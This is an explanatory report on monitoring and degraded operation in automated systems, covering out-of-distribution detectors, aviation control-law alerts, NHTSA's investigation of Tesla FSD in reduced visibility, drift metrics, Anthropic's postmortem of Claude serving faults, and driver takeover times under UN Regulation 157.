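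This design can still work when one camera breaks. But nightfall affects all three cameras at once, and the networks may all perform badly in the dark. The researchers tested small networks on simulated pictures in four kinds of light. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the two estimates.

| Training pictures | Tested in the morning | In the afternoon | Under cloud | At night |
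|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

If all three networks had learned only from daytime pictures, they could all be badly wrong at night. Comparing their outputs would reveal this only if their errors differed.

Each network also has an input filter that is supposed to block abnormal images, but some information is lost before an image reaches it. To keep the networks small, the model's creators reduced each picture to 128 grey values and shifted these so that their average was always 0.5. In the proposed design, the camera units prepare the images before the filter receives them. If they use this method, the filter can't use average brightness, which is the simplest sign of night.

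### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An input filter of this kind is an out-of-distribution detector, which checks whether an input differs from the training data. It scores each input for unfamiliarity and raises an alert above some threshold. Some detectors treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Others use information that softmax discards. For example, lowering all three logits in the pedestrian example by 10 leaves the confidence unchanged but reduces the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials from 4.2 to −5.8. Such a low value suggests that the input matches none of the classes well. A third type stores the features of the training examples and measures how far the new input's features are from the nearest ones.

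Researchers usually report the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. A detector that easily tells runways from handwritten digits may do badly at telling runways from motorways.

The measure also leaves out the base rate. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct. At one picture a second, it will give about 180 false alarms an hour.

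There are also theoretical limits. Developers can't collect examples of everything a system might meet, so a detector often has to learn from familiar inputs alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines when this can work. For a rule h, which classifies inputs and rejects unfamiliar ones, the overall error rate is:

R(h) = (1 − π) × R_in(h) + π × R_out(h)

Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the error rate on unfamiliar ones. If detection is learnable, the lowest possible overall error must equal the average of the lowest possible R_in and the lowest possible R_out, weighted by 1 − π and π. Roughly, a single rule has to be as good on each kind of input as a rule designed for that kind alone.

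A system can't sort two kinds of picture perfectly if some of them look the same. Suppose it should accept pictures of runways and reject pictures of motorways, but haze makes 10% of the runway pictures look exactly like 10% of the motorway pictures. If it accepts these hazy pictures, it wrongly accepts 10% of the motorways, and if it rejects them, it wrongly rejects 10% of the runways. If half of all the pictures show motorways, no rule can get the overall error rate below 5%.

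A system may be unable to learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs even when they don't overlap with in-distribution ones. For one setting without overlap, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that detection is learnable only if the learner can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the rule that rejects everything. That condition is hard for a network of limited size to meet.

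In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider such results too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a fixed number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number needed can vary between cases. Several of the negative results become positive under the second definition. This makes detection more promising as an engineering problem, although a developer may not know how many examples a particular case needs.

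Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss errors and raise false alarms, because a network can give a wrong output for a familiar input and a correct output for an unfamiliar one. For example, the runway network trained on all four kinds of light was trained on about 45,000 night pictures, but its error at night was still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. The detector would not flag a picture for being taken at night, because the training data included so many night pictures.

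Paul and colleagues list the two problems as separate failures. In one, the filter blocks an out-of-distribution input and the network gives no output. In the other, an image has a subtle distortion that the training data lacked, and the network may give a wrong output. The monitor in the earlier example caught 360 errors of one kind but only 40 of the other. It could be a detector that works well on unfamiliar inputs but almost never catches mistakes on familiar-looking ones.

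### How different are learned systems?

One objection to this argument is that conventional automation has also acted on bad data without detecting it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabilizer because of a false reading, and nothing in its calculation indicated that the reading was false. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment gave wrong results that looked correct.

Silent failures are not new, but some can be detected with information already on the aircraft. On the 737 MAX flights, the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed widely, so comparing their readings could have exposed the fault. If a runway detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, adding a second camera will not expose the error, because both cameras will show the same motorway.

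Another objection is that learned systems do give useful signs of their own errors. In the *Torch-Uncertainty* results for ImageNet, the 20% of the ensemble's answers with the lowest confidence contained about 62% of its errors, and the lowest 32% contained about 81%.

A monitor that catches 62% of errors is well worth having, but these photographs resembled the training data. The signal can be much weaker when inputs differ from that data, as Ovadia and colleagues found with DNA from unfamiliar bacteria.

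The sharing of information is therefore largely a matter of degree. Vanes can freeze together, programmers can make the same mistake in geometry, and a network's confidence often contains some evidence of error. The systems differ more sharply in how engineers define a correct output. The 1986 experiment could check a million random cases automatically because someone could write a program to calculate the right answers. Developers use learning to recognize runways in pictures because nobody can write an equivalent program for that task.

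This makes it harder to know what a monitor will miss. An engineer knows that comparing two vanes won't detect faults that affect both readings in the same way. With a learned system, people have to label errors after they occur, and the next error may be of a kind that nobody has labelled. In failure analysis, engineers list a component's possible failures and their effects, but the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that a learned component's abnormal behaviour may not be "identified, or even identifiable".

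### Different sensors and physical checks

The most direct remedy is to give the monitor another source of information. Satellite navigation and a map of the airport could show that the aircraft is above a motorway, however convincing the picture looks. A second type of sensor adds cost, weight and maintenance, and if the two sources disagree, the monitor needs further evidence to identify which one is wrong.

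A cheaper option is to check whether the outputs are physically possible. The runway system estimates both the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose, and these quantities are related. If the aircraft rolls in the direction its nose points, its distance from the centre line changes by:

change in distance = speed × sin(angle) × time

At 40 metres per second and an angle of 2 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by about 1.4 metres each second. If the network's estimate of the sideways position jumps by 6 metres in one second, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The monitor can detect this without examples of what went wrong in the image, and it gets the speed from another sensor.

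But the check can't detect an error that stays constant. If the network mistakes the stripe at the runway's edge for the centre line, its estimates may be 20 metres off and still change at the right rate. A skid or a gust of wind can also trigger a false alarm when the network is right, so designers have to allow some margin.

Each new check adds false alarms. Suppose a system has four independent checks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm every second. Over a 30-second landing roll, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1.2%, or one landing in 84. Designers can require a disagreement to last for a second or two before it counts, but this delays true alerts by the same amount.

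### Limits on use and verified backups

Another approach is to restrict the system to the conditions it is designed for, such as a range of speeds, light levels and types of runway. These conditions are called its operational design domain. A monitor checks them and raises an alert when the system leaves the domain. The monitor can often use ordinary measurements, such as the time of day or the distance to the nearest runway on a map, so it doesn't depend on the network's analysis of the image.

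Checking each condition separately may not be enough. A domain might allow both wet runways and darkness even though the training data contained no wet runways at night. The monitor would then have to check combinations too, and their number grows quickly. A strict domain also means the system is switched off in places where it would have worked. The domain contains only the conditions its designers thought to include, so a motorway in clear daylight may satisfy every limit on light, speed and visibility and still present a condition they left out.

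A system may also detect a problem without having a safe way to respond. In the runway design, a filter that blocks a bad image prevents a misleading steering command. But if the filters block the images from all three cameras, the aircraft has no steering guidance from them, and Paul and colleagues rate that loss as catastrophic too. An alert has limited value if the function has to continue and nothing else can perform it.

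Older systems solved this by responding safely when two programs disagreed, without having to determine which was right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to fly on and land. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

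Designers can pair a learned controller with a simpler backup. The learned controller operates while the aircraft stays inside a safe region, and a monitor switches control to the backup at the boundary. Engineers then need to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly, but they can tolerate more uncertainty about the learned controller. This is a form of runtime assurance, which the FAA (2024) lists in a presentation as a research area supporting its work on AI.

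The boundary has to leave the backup enough room to stop the aircraft's drift. Suppose an aircraft is drifting towards the runway's edge at 2 metres per second. The backup needs one second to take over, during which the aircraft drifts 2 metres. It then takes three seconds to slow the drift steadily to a stop, which uses another 3 metres. If the position measurement can be off by 2 metres, the backup has to take over at least 7 metres from the edge. A boundary farther from the edge protects against larger errors but interrupts the learned controller more often.

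This protection works only if the position measurement is independent of the learned system. If the monitor gets the aircraft's position from the same cameras and networks, a false estimate could keep the learned controller in control as the aircraft leaves the runway. The backup also needs its own way to steer. It might follow a radio beam along the centre line, but then the system could operate only at airports with such a beam, where the cameras are least needed.

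### What EASA and the FAA ask for

European guidance covers several of these checks. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA sets out what a company seeking approval should build into its system:

| Objective | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the learned component's output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
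| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs stay within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions that tell users how to respond to the monitors' results |
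| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe operating conditions, early enough for users to correct the problem |

EXP-05 usefully distinguishes range from distribution, so it covers unusual combinations of values as well as individual values outside their limits. But none of these seven objectives requires a monitor to use different information from the function it checks. A company could address EXP-04 and EXP-07 with a confidence score computed from the same features as the output, and that score could be high when the output is wrong.

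EASA expects more of systems that collaborate closely with a person. In abnormal situations, such a system should be able to determine whether it has stopped working, is working but "providing inappropriate output", or is relying on unreliable information. Conventional monitors can often detect a stopped computer or a failed sensor. Inappropriate output is harder to detect, and a learned component is unlikely to detect it reliably without outside evidence.

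The wider guidance that EASA proposed in June 2026 is the third issue of this paper. It also adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026), and EASA still described the issue as proposed in a paper it prepared for a September conference. In that conference paper, EASA also suggests questions for regulators to ask companies, including how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service.

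Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply its general AI framework to the binding regulations for each area of aviation. The September paper's list of recent work does not include that proposal.

The US FAA released the first version of its AI roadmap in August 2024. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use and which it treats as a research topic. For learned AI, it expects companies to consider the full range of operating conditions before approval. Monitoring in service then becomes part of the aircraft's existing safety-tracking programme, and every updated version of the AI needs its own safety assurance.

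Such monitoring can reveal a pattern of errors across a fleet, and the company can then correct the system, but it doesn't by itself alert a pilot to a wrong output during a flight. For now, the FAA is settling requirements with companies through project-specific papers, on the grounds that a single type of evidence may not suit every use of AI. The FAA-sponsored runway study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

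## Announcing that some capability has been lost

Sometimes a backup controller takes over a whole function, but more often a system loses part of its ability and keeps working without it. The operator then has to adjust to a system that looks much the same but can do less.

### The "PROT LOST" message

On an Airbus A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within limits on pitch, bank, speed, angle of attack and load factor (the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight). These limits prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. When the computers lose data they need, they switch to one of several versions of alternate law, which have fewer protections, or to direct law, which has none.

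Air France flight 447 switched to a version called alternate 2B after its computers rejected the airspeed data.

| | Normal law | Alternate 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | Commands a load factor | Commands a load factor |
| Stick left or right | Commands a rate of roll | Moves the surfaces on the wings directly |
| Load factor protection | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against stalling | Yes | No |
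| Protection against excessive speed | Yes | No |
| Limit speeds on the airspeed display | Yes | No |

The message for the change to alternate law was "PROT LOST". The French accident investigation authority BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) notes that the same message appears for every version of alternate law. The message was also inaccurate, because the load factor protection still worked, and some versions keep reduced protections against high and low speed. The only explicit sign of which version was active was a red "SPD LIM" flag beside the airspeed scale.

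To work out the consequences, the pilots would have had to identify the version from that flag and remember how it differed from the others. The differences affected how they should fly. In turbulence, the pilot had to correct the roll with small sideways inputs, but the nose would stay practically level if he left it alone. The pilot flying tried to control the roll while making fairly strong nose-up inputs. BEA suggests, as one possible explanation, that he had difficulty combining the two types of control.

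The aircraft could also now stall, and its stick gave the pilot less warning than a conventional aircraft's would. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to keep pulling back as the speed drops towards a stall, but in this control law an A330 with too little thrust could slow down and stall without any stick input.

Without the protection, under alternate law, the stall warning may be the only thing that alerts pilots in time. They almost never hear it under normal law, because the computers prevent the stall. Turbulence can set it off briefly at a typical cruising speed, where the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that triggers it. BEA found that crews in earlier cases of unreliable airspeed had tended to treat the warning as spurious.

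A useful message about a partial loss covers what the system has lost, what still works, what the operator must do now, and whether the lost function will come back. On Air France 447, the crew would have learned from such a message that the aircraft could stall, that the load factor protection remained, and that they should make small roll corrections and obey the stall warning.

The fourth part matters because functions lost for the same reason can return in different ways. Ice crystals usually block an airspeed probe for only a minute or two. On the A330, the green guidance bars came back on their own when the data seemed valid again, but the autopilot and automatic thrust stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. A pilot who doesn't know which functions return on their own may wait for one that must be switched back on, or follow one that has returned too early.

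A message with all four parts takes longer to read, and reading messages was already distracting the crew from flying. The display could put the most urgent consequence first, for example "STALL PROTECTION LOST, OBEY STALL WARNING", and leave the rest for a second page. Even this might not have saved the flight. The pilots were startled, and they recognized that they had lost the airspeed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

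### How a camera loses range

A car that drives with cameras can check them in several ways. The electronics can confirm that pictures are arriving on time and that the sensor's voltage and temperature are normal. Software can then check the pictures themselves. Mud on the lens leaves a patch that stays still while the rest of the scene moves, a low sun turns a large area pure white, and fog reduces contrast. Developers can also train a separate network on pictures labelled "fog", "glare" or "dirty lens" and have it alert the driver when its score crosses a threshold.

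Fog doesn't trip the hardware checks because the camera is working perfectly and delivers an accurate picture of fog. The loss depends on distance. If visibility is the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast, then:

share of contrast kept = 0.05^(distance / visibility)

With a visibility of 200 metres, the shares are:

| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Contrast kept |
|---|---|
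| 20 m | 74% |
| 50 m | 47% |
| 100 m | 22% |
| 150 m | 11% |

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs about 110 metres to stop if it starts braking after 1.5 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second. At that distance, a stationary vehicle keeps about a fifth of its contrast and fills a small part of the picture. The nearby road fills much more of the picture and still looks clear. A check on the picture's average contrast may therefore pass while the network is already failing to detect vehicles at the distance where the car has to start braking.

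Confidence scores don't solve this problem either, because a detector scores only the objects it finds. A vehicle it misses has no score that could fall below a threshold.

A monitor could instead measure the loss by its effect, for example by recording how far away the network first detects other vehicles. If that distance drops from 150 metres to 60, the car can keep driving in a degraded mode at a lower speed. With the same braking and delay, it could stop within 60 metres from about 73 km/h. The car could then tell the driver specifically that its detection range is too short for the current speed and that it is slowing down. This measurement needs other traffic, though, so it would not work on an empty road where the first vehicle ahead is stationary.

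### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's software detects this kind of loss and alerts drivers in time. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. In mid-2021, Tesla began phasing out radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect degraded camera performance.

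NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. By the end of the first stage, on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

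Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. One would expect this pattern if the same poor images caused both the driving software and the check on it to fail, which would be a common-cause failure. NHTSA has not determined that this is the cause.

Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a company searches its records for drives in which the software detected poor visibility, it will miss the crashes in which the software did not detect it.

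The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA examines a suspected defect in more depth. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It was still at this stage in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

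Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Better signal processing might well help when bright light overwhelms part of a picture, but it would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and what confidence value triggers each alert. It also asks how long FSD takes to recognize an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Another request concerns changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in misses.

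In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to respond. By the cockpit standard, the alert went from a warning to something below a caution, since a caution has to reach the crew through at least two senses. The alerts that several crews missed in the NASA study were also purely visual. Removing the chime could still make sense if it sounded too often without a good reason.

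Drivers also interpret an alert based on what they already believe about the system. NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this may see a yellow message as unimportant. According to the agency, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

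Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including the ones about driver alerts, the individual crashes and the changes to reduce false braking.

### Drift monitoring

A model's performance can also decline after deployment because the world changes, a problem engineers call drift. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the right answer for the same input may change, as when doctors redefine a disease. Ideally, engineers would track the model's error rate, but the right answers may arrive weeks after the predictions or never. Engineers therefore often monitor drift by comparing data available immediately, such as inputs or confidence scores, with those from a period when the model worked well.

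A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide the values into bins and compare the share in each bin now with its share in the reference period:

PSI = Σ (share now − reference share) × ln(share now / reference share)

The table works this out for the confidence scores of an invented X-ray classifier.

| Confidence | Reference share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
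|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 70–80% | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| 80–90% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 90–100% | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |

The contributions add up to a PSI of 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher is a major change. The hospital should therefore investigate.

The index measures change, which may or may not mean that the model has become less accurate. A new clinic might send more difficult cases, and the model might handle them well and give them suitably lower scores. The opposite case, in which the model becomes less accurate but its scores hardly change, is more dangerous. This may happen if the new scanner's images lead the model to make confident mistakes. It also happens if doctors redefine the disease, because the images and scores stay the same but some of the model's answers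 are now wrong.

Engineers can find such errors only by comparing some of the system's outputs with correct answers, for example by having radiologists check a random sample each week. Messages to staff should say only what the evidence supports. A high PSI supports a message like "this week's images differ from those used to test the system", but engineers need checked cases before they can say that accuracy has dropped.

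### Why gradual loss escapes thresholds

An abrupt loss is easier to detect than a gradual one because the values before and after it differ sharply. On the A330, the flight-control computers normally use the median of three airspeed measurements, and one of their checks trips if the value they use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check works well for ice, which can block a probe almost instantly. A measurement that drifted by one knot per second would never trip it. Comparing the three measurements could catch the drift if they diverged, but not if all three drifted together.

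The same thing can happen with the X-ray classifier. Suppose its scores shift from the reference shares to the current ones in equal steps over 20 weeks. If the monitor compares each week with the one before, the real change adds only about 0.0006 to the PSI. With 1,000 images a week, chance alone would produce about 0.006, ten times as much. The monitor would never detect the shift, although the total change is large. If it compared each week with the original reference period, the PSI would pass 0.1 in week 14.

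Keeping a fixed reference doesn't help if the loss is too small to stand out in any one week. Suppose radiologists check 200 of the classifier's outputs each week and normally find 16 errors. The number varies by chance, so the hospital sets the alert at 28 errors to avoid frequent false alarms. If the true error rate rises from 8% to 11%, the expected number is only 22. Most weeks will stay below the threshold, and the first alert will take about nine weeks on average.

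The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method detects such a change sooner by adding up small excesses. The hospital chooses a value between the normal and degraded weekly error counts, here 19. Each week it adds the number of errors minus 19 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alert when it reaches 12.

| Week | Errors in 200 outputs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 |
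| 2 | 23 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 |
| 4 | 22 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 | 15 |

The total reaches the alert level in week 5, although no single week came close to 28 errors. On average, this version takes about five weeks to detect the change. False alarms are no more common than with the simple threshold, because in normal weeks the total tends to fall back to zero. But by the time a five-week alert arrives, staff have used five weeks of degraded outputs, so the message should also identify the period whose results they may need to recheck.

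### Three faults that degraded Claude

A language model's answers can get worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude, a family of language models made by the company Anthropic, lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail:

| Began | Fault | Effect |
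|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The company sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers disturbed the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in computer code |
| 25–26 August | New code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

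Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The symptoms differed between models and platforms, and with the compiler fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The company's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final answer may therefore miss the problem. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, which made it harder to find and reproduce the bad answers.

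Averages can also hide a fault of this kind. The routing fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If the model normally completed 90% of tasks, but only 70% on those servers, its overall completion rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. That is too small to detect reliably in a 1,000-task test, where chance can move the result by about 2 points either way. Tests run only on correctly configured servers would show no drop.

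Some users noticed the loss much more than others. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so one user could get a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change it made that day.

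Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty setting and replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler fault with an exact one. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The company still asks users to report bad answers, since they may notice faults that its tests don't cover.

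Anthropic informed users through *Model output quality* (2025), a series of updates on its public status page. On 12 September it announced that it had identified the causes and taken steps against each, and on 17 September that it had resolved the incident. A public notice is useful, but it can't identify which of the answers a user received came from a faulty server. A programmer who had used Claude throughout August would need that information to decide which code to recheck.

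### Fallback models

A provider may also cause a partial loss on purpose, by sending requests to a smaller fallback model when its best model is overloaded or unavailable. Users then get a weaker answer instead of an error message. Anthropic said in its postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Another provider could reasonably decide that a weaker answer is better than none.

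The provider doesn't have to detect this loss as it would fog or drift, because its software switches the models and can record the switch. Whether users learn of it depends on the provider and the application's developer. A programming interface may return the model's name with each answer, but users of an app built on that interface will see the name only if the app displays it.

If a system switches to a weaker fallback model without telling users, they may trust its answers too much. Suppose someone checks 50 answers from the stronger model, finds one error and stops checking. If the fallback model makes errors on 10% of the same kind of question, the next 50 answers will contain about five errors, and the user will have no reason to look for them.

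A notice for every switch to a weaker model would soon become a nuisance, and the weaker model may do simple tasks, such as correcting spelling, just as well. When the difference matters, as in checking whether two drugs interact, the app should name the model next to the answer and state which tasks that model does less reliably. The app should also offer to wait for the stronger model, and mark the affected answers so the user can repeat those requests later.

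## Handing control to a person or to a safe stop

Sometimes an automated system can't continue even in a degraded mode. In a car, the driver usually has to take over, but may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. If the driver doesn't respond, some cars can stop by themselves. A car with no driver can send a remote helper a request for guidance.

### Who has to watch the road

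SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, as with Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the driver supervises the car and must notice when something goes wrong, with or without an alert. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver can do something else but must take over on request.

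Whether the driver must watch the road depends on who is supposed to detect a problem. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still see the danger. At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away, so the car has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to alert the driver to take over. If it doesn't, there may be nobody watching the road.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries apply, regulates the two arrangements separately. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver, and Regulation 157 covers systems that drive on motorways until they prompt the driver to resume control. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise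 automation.

### From looking up to driving well

Suppose a Level 3 car approaches roadworks that are missing from its map. The car detects that the lane markings end and issues a takeover request. The driver puts down a phone, looks up, and works out which lane is closed and whether a lorry is alongside. They then take the wheel and steer, and need a few more seconds to settle the car in its new lane. These stages overlap, and a driver can easily grip the wheel before knowing which way to steer.

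Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that studies measure takeover time in two ways. Some measure the time until the driver touches the controls. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel. Two of the studies they reviewed found that the time drivers take to get ready at the controls hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. This time therefore indicates little about whether the driver has understood the road ahead.

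Even a deliberate input may be a bad one. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car as separate abilities that return at different speeds. A driver who glances up when asked and replies "I'm ready" may have understood the scene or may just be complying, and answering takes attention away from the road.

Having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover, according to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a model designed to predict how well people drive in the first seconds after a handover. The model assumes that drivers misjudge distances, react strongly to objects that seem to rush towards them, and need time to turn a decision into a movement. It updates its estimates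 of these limits from the driver's steering and braking. In a test with 41 participants, it caught more of the hazardous takeovers, and caught them earlier, than versions with fixed estimates. A car could use such a prediction to correct a dangerous input.

Control in these first seconds is hard to predict. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to tell good control from bad within a three-second window. It scored 64% on a measure that combines hit rate and predictive value.

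The type of hazard also affects how long the driver needs. In a simulator study, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene while doing no other task, holding a conversation or memorizing information. They responded faster and more steadily to the crash scene, and their manoeuvres were longer and more variable when the hazard was a pedestrian. The conversation and memory tasks affected their driving less than the type of hazard did. A takeover request timed for a stationary obstacle could therefore be too late for a moving one.

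### How much time drivers need

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer continue. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on how long this budget should be. They cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature that found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. For takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the means ranged only from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so simulator results may not match those on real roads.

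The budgets that researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. The table shows five of the experiments in the review.

| Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover times | Budget suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.1 and 2.9 s | At least 7 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.1 and 1.9 s | 7.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.3 and 2.8 s | 8 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.8 and 1.8 s | 7 s |
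| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 s | 15 s |

In all five experiments, the suggested time budget is the longest one tested (or anything longer), so they can't show whether even more time would have been better. In three of them, drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, so a short takeover time can reflect time pressure as much as readiness.

Drivers also need time after their first input. Liang and colleagues call this the takeover buffer:

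time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Across one set of studies, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. In one experiment, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the researchers' limit.

Average response times are a poor guide because some people take much longer than most. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to make a deliberate input, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 1 in 12 of these drivers would make no deliberate input within 7 seconds, and about 1 in 80 would make none within 10. The experiment involved no immediate danger, so some drivers may not have hurried.

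A longer time budget has drawbacks too. If the request comes long before any visible problem, the driver may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the budget grows, up to a point, and then slowly get worse, and that cars should adjust the budget to each driver and situation. They have not measured this curve. To adjust the budget, a car would have to predict how long its driver will need to take over.

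### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets legal requirements for such a handover in automated lane-keeping systems. It covers roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a fourth supplement to this series as adopted.

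The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The same applies to a failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation.

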